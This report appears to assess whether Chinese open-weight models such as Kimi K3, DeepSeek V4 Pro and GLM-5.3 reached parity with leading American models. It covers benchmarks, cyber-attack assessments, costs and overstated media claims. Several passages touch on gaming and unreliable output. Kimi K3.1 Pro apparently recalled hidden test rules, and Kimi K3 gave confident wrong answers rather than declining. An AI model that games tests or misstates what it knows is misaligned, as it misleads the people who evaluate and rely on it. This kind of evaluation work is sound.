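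In CAISI's tests, K2 Thinking had the best score on SMT 2025, although its lead over GPT-5 was less than one problem out of 58. It was also within a point of the best score on MMLU-Pro. But it trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points on Cybench and Opus 4 by more than 10 points on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" over V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench and about 7 points higher on each mathematics test, but only 1 point higher on SWE-bench Verified and no higher on Cybench.

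Moonshot reported a score of 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points above CAISI's. That difference does not show that Moonshot exaggerated, because CAISI's harness also lowered GPT-5's score, from the 74.9% OpenAI reported to 63.0%. Moonshot's model trailed GPT-5 by almost 4 points on the developers' figures and almost 7 on CAISI's, so the two sets of results differ by only about 3 points on the gap between the models.

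### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The contrast between tests was sharpest for V4 Pro. On OTIS-AIME 2025, it scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of one problem in 30. On FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad and research problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. But it scored only 44% on the software test PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and 46% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

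In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the original, and the score is the largest share of those tests that it passes. The model has a budget of a million weighted tokens, in which the tokens it writes count in full and the tokens it reads count for less.

V4 Pro did well on public tests and badly on the private PortBench. The American models' scores make it harder to conclude that this is because V4 Pro was trained on the public tests but not on PortBench.

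| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small closed model, scored slightly below V4 Pro on both tests, with a slightly larger gap between its two scores. CAISI rated the two models similarly overall, at 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for V4 Pro. So PortBench seems to separate the strongest models from the rest, including weaker American ones. Contamination could still explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's models may have seen SWE-bench problems too. But V4 Pro's low PortBench score is not evidence that DeepSeek trained for tests more than its American rivals did.

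### GLM-5.2

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it called the model the strongest open one on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token usage. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

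| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

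GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 within the margins of error in mathematics and on GPQA Diamond. In software engineering, the field Z.ai had emphasised, it trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench, where CAISI found it significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6.

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, a larger drop than its lead over Opus 4.8 on any mathematics test. CAISI evidently tried to get the best out of GLM-5.2, which makes the model's poor software results more credible. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the weights, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers, and checked that it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition.

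CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in April and GLM-5.2 six months behind in June, but much of the difference may come from a change in the tests. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, out of the GLM-5.2 evaluation. On the seven tests in the table, GLM-5.2 was never more than about 2 points ahead of V4 Pro, and it was slightly behind on PortBench and PUMaC. It did do better on CAISI's cyber challenges.

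Artificial Analysis found a bigger improvement. Its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the Intelligence Index, 7 points above V4 Pro and 11 above GLM-5.1, its predecessor with the same number of parameters. The largest gains over GLM-5.1 were in scientific reasoning, including 16 points on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, though GLM-5.2 still solved only 21% of them.

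GLM-5.2 did match a frontier model, GPT-5.5, on one of Artificial Analysis' tests. GDPval-AA v2 gives models realistic office work and up to 250 turns to complete it. A panel of frontier models compares the results, and the ratings put human performance at 1000. GLM-5.2 was rated 1524, in line with GPT-5.5. If these ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, the judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work to the human baseline about 95% of the time. That would be remarkable, but it may also mean that AI judges favour the way AI models write, and GPT-4's generous marks for Vicuna are a reason to be careful.

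### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a month after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai trained the model on longer software projects, some resembling several days of a senior engineer's work.

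The gains were small on older tests and much larger on newer ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the leading models all score close to 88%, the score rose from 81.0% to 88.2%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, it rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Someone who looked only at version 2.1 in June would have thought GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier in command-line work, even though it could do almost none of the tasks in version 3.0.

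In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, a test of automating business tasks. It lost to both on the software test DeepSWE, scoring 66.9% to their 69.7% and 72.7%, and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

Most of these scores are Z.ai's own, and in some cases it changed the test. It removed anti-cheating checks from PostTrainBench and one SWE-Marathon task because they flagged legitimate solutions, and had a language model inspect the work instead. The reason may be sound, but results from the altered tests are not strictly comparable with results from the originals.

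Outsiders ran two of the tests, and GLM-5.3 did well on both. On GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis rated it at 1769, ahead of Fable 5 at 1743 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1730. A 26-point lead would mean winning about 54% of comparisons with Fable 5, which is close to a tie. On FrontierSWE, a test run by the company Proximal using difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 came second with a dominance score of 78%, behind Fable 5 at 88%. GLM-5.2 came fifth. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists GLM-5.3 at 60 on the Intelligence Index, eighth among 181 models.

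Together these results support Z.ai's claim to be near the frontier in coding and office work, but not a claim of general parity. Semafor nevertheless reported a claim that GLM-5.3 had "parity with the Western AI frontier", although Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, had described the model more modestly as "built to code". KrASIA pointed out that second place on FrontierSWE did not make GLM-5.3 better than Fable 5 in general.

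GLM-5.3 is also a text model, so the table leaves out vision. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind closed ones on a test that uses photographs to assess reasoning about furniture assembly.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and its own benchmarks put the model about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An independent index gave this claim more support than any earlier parity claim. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. These scores evidently come from a harder version of the index than the one used in August, when GLM-5.3 scored 60 but ranked only eighth.

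K3.1 Pro's scores are still open to doubt because the model reproduced hidden test rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and lost almost 16 points when researchers altered familiar software tasks. If its other scores benefited in the same way, an index of public tests would not show it.

### Cyber skills

UK AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind in cyber security through most of 2025, but that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind. The four-month figure comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, which UK AISI graded by the experience a person would need, from general technical knowledge to more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did as well as models four months older at every level. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of cyber skills even when it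 came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or long-term planning ability.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best from them. But the best closed models had also improved sharply in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Matching a model from February did not guarantee that open developers could soon match that improvement. In July, CAISI and UK AISI placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but still well short of the newest closed models.

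By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They put the lag at six to seven months and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

UK AISI counted from one model's release to another's, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the lag on the same scores is four to five months, well inside UK AISI's range, so Epoch AI's result does not mean that the gap had widened again since UK AISI's study.

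Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best American models, but only at finding and verifying software flaws. The lead was less than a percentage point on about 1,500 tasks, small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was weaker at the later stages of an attack, where it scored far below Anthropic's best model in Z.ai's own table.

All these comparisons measure what models can do, which is sometimes more than customers can get from them. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse more requests, so the gap between open and closed models is smaller in practice for users whose requests the closed models would block.

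### Cost and real use

Whether open models are cheaper in independent tests depends heavily on which closed model they are compared with. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. But by 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

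CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model with a similar price to V4 Pro and similar scores on public tests. It counted only tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but less for output and about a fifth as much for text that the model had already processed. The lower price for processed text favours V4 Pro in long agent tasks, where a model rereads the same files many times.

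UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with a large model and found a far bigger saving. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although UK AISI ran the open models through other providers.

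The newest open models are less of a bargain. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Benchmarks also cannot show whether people find a model useful. In its first month, K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as R1 over the same period, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Downloads are a poor measure of usefulness too. R1 was one of the most famous open models ever released, but Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but it fits R1's weakness as an agent.

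They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 different because both can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. They also report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March 2026. The two figures are months apart, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Still, use on that scale is hard to explain if open models are good only at tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

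Epoch AI tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short reports and building data tools. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but neither reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models were strongest on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open models struggled even with this kind of work.

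## How did Kimi K3's scores travel from a leaderboard to Washington?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. By Saturday, journalists had written that China had erased America's lead in AI, technology shares had fallen around the world, and an adviser to President Trump had used the model to argue against regulation. A week later, officials were citing a test of K3's cyber skills to argue that America was still ahead. The scores behind both arguments were sound, but people cited them without the conditions attached to them.

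### The launch claims

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, was more modest than most of what followed. Moonshot wrote that the model's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it consistently beat the other models tested. The results supported this, with K3 beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on only 12. K3 also beat Sol on 19, so Moonshot could even have claimed a slight lead over Sol.

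Moonshot had put Sol ahead of K3, but on the first day Fortune reported that Moonshot claimed to have "substantially outperformed" Sol as well as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Nineteen wins in 35 would not justify "substantially", even without Moonshot's admission.

The choice of tests also limited the claim. scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks into 12 on vision, 12 on agent work, 8 on coding and 3 on reasoning and knowledge. None covered cyber security, biology, chemistry or very long texts, and mathematics appeared only in a visual test and as part of broader exams. The table also did not show how many tokens each model needed. Early outside results in mathematics were weak. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

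Moonshot expanded the table to 45 benchmarks in the model card it released with the weights for *Kimi K3*. K3 led Sol on 30 of the 44 tests with scores for both models, but led Fable 5 on only 15 of 41. Some of those 15 leads were tiny, such as 34.8 to 34.7 on a spreadsheet test. K3's lead of 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long software tasks, is also doubtful. Moonshot disclosed in a footnote that Fable 5 had switched to a fallback on 35% of those tasks, apparently because of its safeguards, which may have lowered its score.

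### The two leaderboards

K3's most famous result came from Arena, the voting site once called Chatbot Arena. On its front-end coding board, developers compare two web pages without knowing which model built each one, and their votes put K3 first, ahead of Fable 5 and Sol. The board measures how well a model builds pages that people like, which is useful but a small part of programming. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* notes that K3 ranked considerably lower on Arena's overall text board.

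Artificial Analysis (2026) published a broader result on 17 July, ranking K3 third on the Intelligence Index with a score of 57. It judged K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and Sol, much as Moonshot had. K3 also came second, behind Fable 5, on a private test of long office projects, a result that is harder to explain by training on familiar questions.

The same evaluation showed a weakness in K3's factual reliability. When K3 did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Its share of correct answers also rose, from 33% to 46%.

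K3 was not especially cheap either, at $0.94 per task on the index. That was about half as much as Opus 4.8 ($1.80) but only slightly less than Sol ($1.04). Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro $0.04.

### Headlines and markets

*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), from the news site Axios, warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how well it did real work. Axios then published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which opened by declaring that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

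The second article's headline was broader than its evidence, which consisted of the front-end board, a place above Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking, and a lower price. The article said K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", but the headline left out that condition. On 18 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) softened the wording to "all but erased", still citing the front-end board.

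Axios made the change look more sudden by contrasting K3 with estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave that range in May, but only for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's launch scores included no cyber tests, so they could not show that this gap had closed.

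On Friday 17 July the Nasdaq fell 1.4%. *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough* (Towfighi and Isidore) linked the fall to fears about the boom in AI spending. Nvidia lost 2.8%, and share indexes fell 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo (OPB, *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, 2026). *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the day with the sell-off that followed DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

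K3 was probably only part of the cause of the sell-off. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes the launch as adding to it. Seoul's market, which was closed that Friday, had moved by more than 6% on three days that week. Shares also fell 3% in Shanghai, which fits worry about AI profits better than a belief that China was winning.

### Sacks and Fedasiuk

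David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded to K3 on the day of the market fall. He called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place on the front-end board for the first time and was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. His description was fair, and he named the test on which K3 came first.

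Sacks went much further in his policy conclusion, writing "This is how you lose the AI race" and blaming bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Pre-approval was still a proposal, so it could not have helped Moonshot catch up. Sacks could reasonably argue that such a rule would slow American companies in future, but K3's scores were no evidence of how large that effect would be.

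Others drew different lessons from the same model. According to The Next Web's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a congressional investigation.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded from K3's results that China's gap with the U.S., usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". His report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", is quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* left out "something approaching" and gave the gap as "a matter of weeks". The Chamber's headline gave it as a "couple of weeks".

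One measure, the Intelligence Index, does support Fedasiuk. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 49 and 37 days earlier, so the lag was five to seven weeks. But scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. A trend line through the same index gave a lag of 2.9 months.

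White House officials said that Moonshot had used distillation to steal K3's abilities from Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, disagreed that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though his employer competes with Moonshot. The dispute matters for judging how much Chinese developers can do alone, but it has little bearing on how capable K3 is, because a model that gained its skills by distillation still has them.

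### The cyber assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch, with results in a field that Moonshot's table had left out.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the 76% average of the best American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 achieved it on none. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 only about one time in 20, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

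The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

That single success is important for safety. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's other tests.

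UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. They also estimated each model's overall cyber ability and plotted it against release date. They based K3's estimate on ExploitBench alone but used more tasks, in more areas of cyber security, for the other models, so they gave K3 a wider margin of error.

A margin of error doesn't account for the test's narrow scope. All 41 tasks concern one piece of software, V8, so adding more of them would make K3's V8 score more precise but wouldn't show how well K3 attacks other targets. The network test partly fills this gap, since it involves different skills and the models finished in the same order. Together the two tests are good evidence that K3 was well behind in cyber attacks in July, but they don't measure its writing, mathematics or office work.

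### The claim stretched the other way

Shen reported that K3 trailed in its ability to launch cyberattacks, which was the subject of the tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, made a broader claim. He wrote that CAISI's report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI.

Lutnick's conclusion was true, and Moonshot had said much the same at launch. But he presented a preliminary test of cyber skills as if it measured AI in general. Tom's Hardware (2025) had reported him using the word "dominates" about DeepSeek's models, but he did not repeat it this time.

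Sacks endorsed Lutnick's statement. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that by 25 July he was writing that the panic over Kimi had to stop, that American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even wider if one counted unreleased models. He added that President Trump's light approach to regulation was working. Eight days earlier he had cited K3's success as a reason to avoid new rules, and he was now citing its failure to catch up as evidence for the same policy. Both arguments could be right, but his view of regulation evidently did not depend on how far behind K3 was.

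Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed in Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, first said that the joint assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Two paragraphs later he described China as staying "around 6–8 months behind the United States", without limiting the estimate to cyber. He also said that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Fable, although Moonshot had written that K3 trailed them.

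Exaggeration in K3's favour also continued after the assessment. On 27 July the Washington Examiner published *China blows past America on AI* (2026), although the article itself described China as "closing the gap". When Moonshot released the weights, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 published *刚刚Kimi K3开源！* ("Kimi K3 has just gone open source"). Its summary called K3 fully comparable to Fable 5 in coding, agent and vision tests at less than a tenth of the cost. But K3 had lost to Fable 5 on most tests in Moonshot's own table, and Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5.

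Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". He used this to argue for a stronger CAISI, whose director had resigned in July after three months in the job. Of the political statements about K3, Khanna's was the closest to independent estimates, and he qualified it with "potentially".

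### How far K3 narrowed the gap

Those estimates ranged from a few weeks to about six months.

| Basis for the estimate | K3's lag behind American models |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, as scaling01 read it | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index, as Raschka read it | 3.1 months |
| Lambert's judgement in Interconnects | 3 to 5 months |
| Preliminary ECI, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
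| Mowshowitz's judgement in *On Kimi K3* | at least 4 months, with a median guess of 6 |
| Cyber assessment, as McGuire read it | about 6 months |

The ECI figure is the best early estimate of general ability, because the index combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. scaling01 calculated it before Epoch AI published a score for K3, using Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's. The estimate of 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2) placed K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. At the top of the interval, K3 would have been level with GPT-5.5, and the lag would have been under three months.

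scaling01 had first tried to predict K3's ECI from its Intelligence Index score, which gave 158.3. The lower figure from actual test results suggests that K3 was relatively strong on the kinds of work the Intelligence Index favours. Mowshowitz also suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice. All its benchmark scores came from maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol needed in similar tests.

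Even so, the first reaction was right that something had changed. By yaroslavvb's method, the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June to 1.2 months for K3. On ECI, K3 was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, while the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points from January to May. The ECI comparison makes K3 look slightly better than it should because it sets a launch-day figure against an average.

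The improvement on ECI looks smaller when measured in months, because the frontier advanced rapidly in early 2026. In April, K2.6 was five months behind the first model with a higher score, and in July, K3 was 4.4 months behind.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no open model had been so close to the frontier since R1. He thought the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a debated estimate, to perhaps three to five. K3 came second on another composite index, from the testing company Vals AI. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said K3 was the first open model it had tested that came near the frontier on its FrontierCode 1.1 benchmark. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill that helps developers train their next models.

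Moonshot came closer still with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag when the weights came out was, by Raschka's count, a month shorter than K3's had been. But the model appeared to recall hidden test rules, which leaves some doubt about how much of that gain was real. By 3 December, Moonshot had released no newer model, and the lag had grown back to almost what K3's was in July.

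## How often have parity claims held up?

Independent testing largely supported Moonshot's own claim for Kimi K3, but not the broader versions that others repeated. Applying the same checks to every release since 2023 shows how common this pattern is.

### Coding rules

The count covers 16 open models whose developers compared them with a leading closed model. It leaves out V3.1, which DeepSeek compared only with its own R1-0528. Each model is assessed on four questions. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts, and "unknown" means the available tests are not enough to answer the question.

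- Did an outsider confirm the score? "Yes" requires someone other than the developer to have measured at least one of the scores in the developer's results, or to have repeated one and got about the same figure. A lower score from a different harness counts as unknown, because the harness may be the cause.
- Did parity hold on held-out tests of the same skill? Questions written after the model's release also count as held-out.
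- Did parity hold across a broad suite? "Yes" requires the model to be level with at least one of its named rivals on an outside index of many tests, within the margin of error. A developer's own table can supply a "no" if it shows the model far behind in another field, but it cannot supply a "yes".
- How large was the measured lag? The table gives the backward-looking lag at release, as a range where methods disagree.

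Many of the unknowns in the column on confirmed scores are scores that only the model's developer has reported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results, defines these as first-party-only scores. Confirmation by an outsider cannot rule out contamination, so the table has a separate column for held-out tests.

### The table

| Model | Named rivals | Score confirmed? | Held on held-out tests? | Held across a broad suite? | Lag in months |
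|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT, Bard | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | unknown | unknown | yes | up to 2.3 |
| Reflection 70B | GPT-4o | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unknown | unknown | no | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | yes | yes | mixed | 4.3 |
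| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter version | GPT-4o | unknown | unknown | no | unknown |
| s1-32B | o1-preview | unknown | unknown | no | unknown |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o | mixed | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | unknown | unknown | no | unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | yes | no | mixed | 2.2 to 8 |
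| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | yes | no | no | 3.4 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | unknown | yes | yes | 1.2 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | unknown | no | 4 to 5 (cyber only) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | unknown | unknown | yes | 2.1 |

A few of these answers needed judgement. R1 gets a "mixed" for breadth because it tied with o1 in Chatbot Arena's votes but matched only the earlier o1-preview on the Progress Index. V4 Pro gets the same rating because CAISI rated it well below Opus 4.6, but it scored level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later release than Opus 4.6, on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3 was a few points behind the leading closed models in independent testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

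Kimi K3 gets a "yes" on held-out tests because of its result on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks with thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1543 and Opus 4.8 at 1347. If these ratings follow the Elo formula used in chess, K3's work would beat Opus 4.8's in about three of every four comparisons. Only Fable 5 rated higher than K3, at 1574.

### Totals

Outsiders confirmed a score for four of the 16 models and failed to confirm one for Reflection 70B. Results were mixed for Llama 4 Maverick and are unknown for the other ten. On held-out tests of the same skill, parity held for two models and failed for two, with 12 unknown. Across a broad suite of tests, it held for three models, failed for six and was mixed for two, with five unknown.

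All eight models with a measured lag trailed the frontier by two months or more on at least one measure, although K3 trailed by only about five weeks on its most favourable measure.

A developer's claim can be true and still get a "no" for breadth. Moonshot compared K2 Thinking with GPT-5 on two tests that allow tools, Z.ai compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus on coding, and s1's headline result was in competition mathematics. In these cases the "no" applies to a broader reading than the results supported, whoever made it.

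### Bad scores and broad readings

Reflection 70B is the only model in the set whose announced scores outsiders tried and failed to reproduce, and the cause may have been an error. Llama 4's rating was real but was for an unreleased version. No case in the table has been shown to be a fabrication.

Overextended claims are more common. Eight models are rated "no" or "mixed" for breadth, and nobody has shown that any of their scores were false. For four of them (R1, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), an outsider confirmed at least one score. These four are the clearest examples of accurate results that do not support a claim of general parity.

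The table is therefore consistent with the view that scores that can't be reproduced are less common than accurate scores that are read too broadly, but it has too few cases to show how rare they are. It has evidence on whether the scores were right for only six models, one of which failed outright, so the true failure rate could be from under 1% to about 64%. Studies that compare many self-reported scores with independent ones give a better estimate.

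### Self-reported and independent scores

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with its own measurement.

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
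| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Developers' scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The average gap was 1.1 points without Mistral, whose score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. The three open-weight models with self-reported scores, R1, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, averaged 1.0 point above Epoch AI's results, compared with 1.3 points for the four closed American models, so open developers evidently did not favour themselves more than closed ones on this test.

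Epoch AI's significance test is lenient, though. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and most of the standard error of 2 to 3 points comes from which questions happened to be included. Developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this affected both scores alike. A difference of 2.8 points could therefore be real even if it isn't significant under Epoch AI's test.

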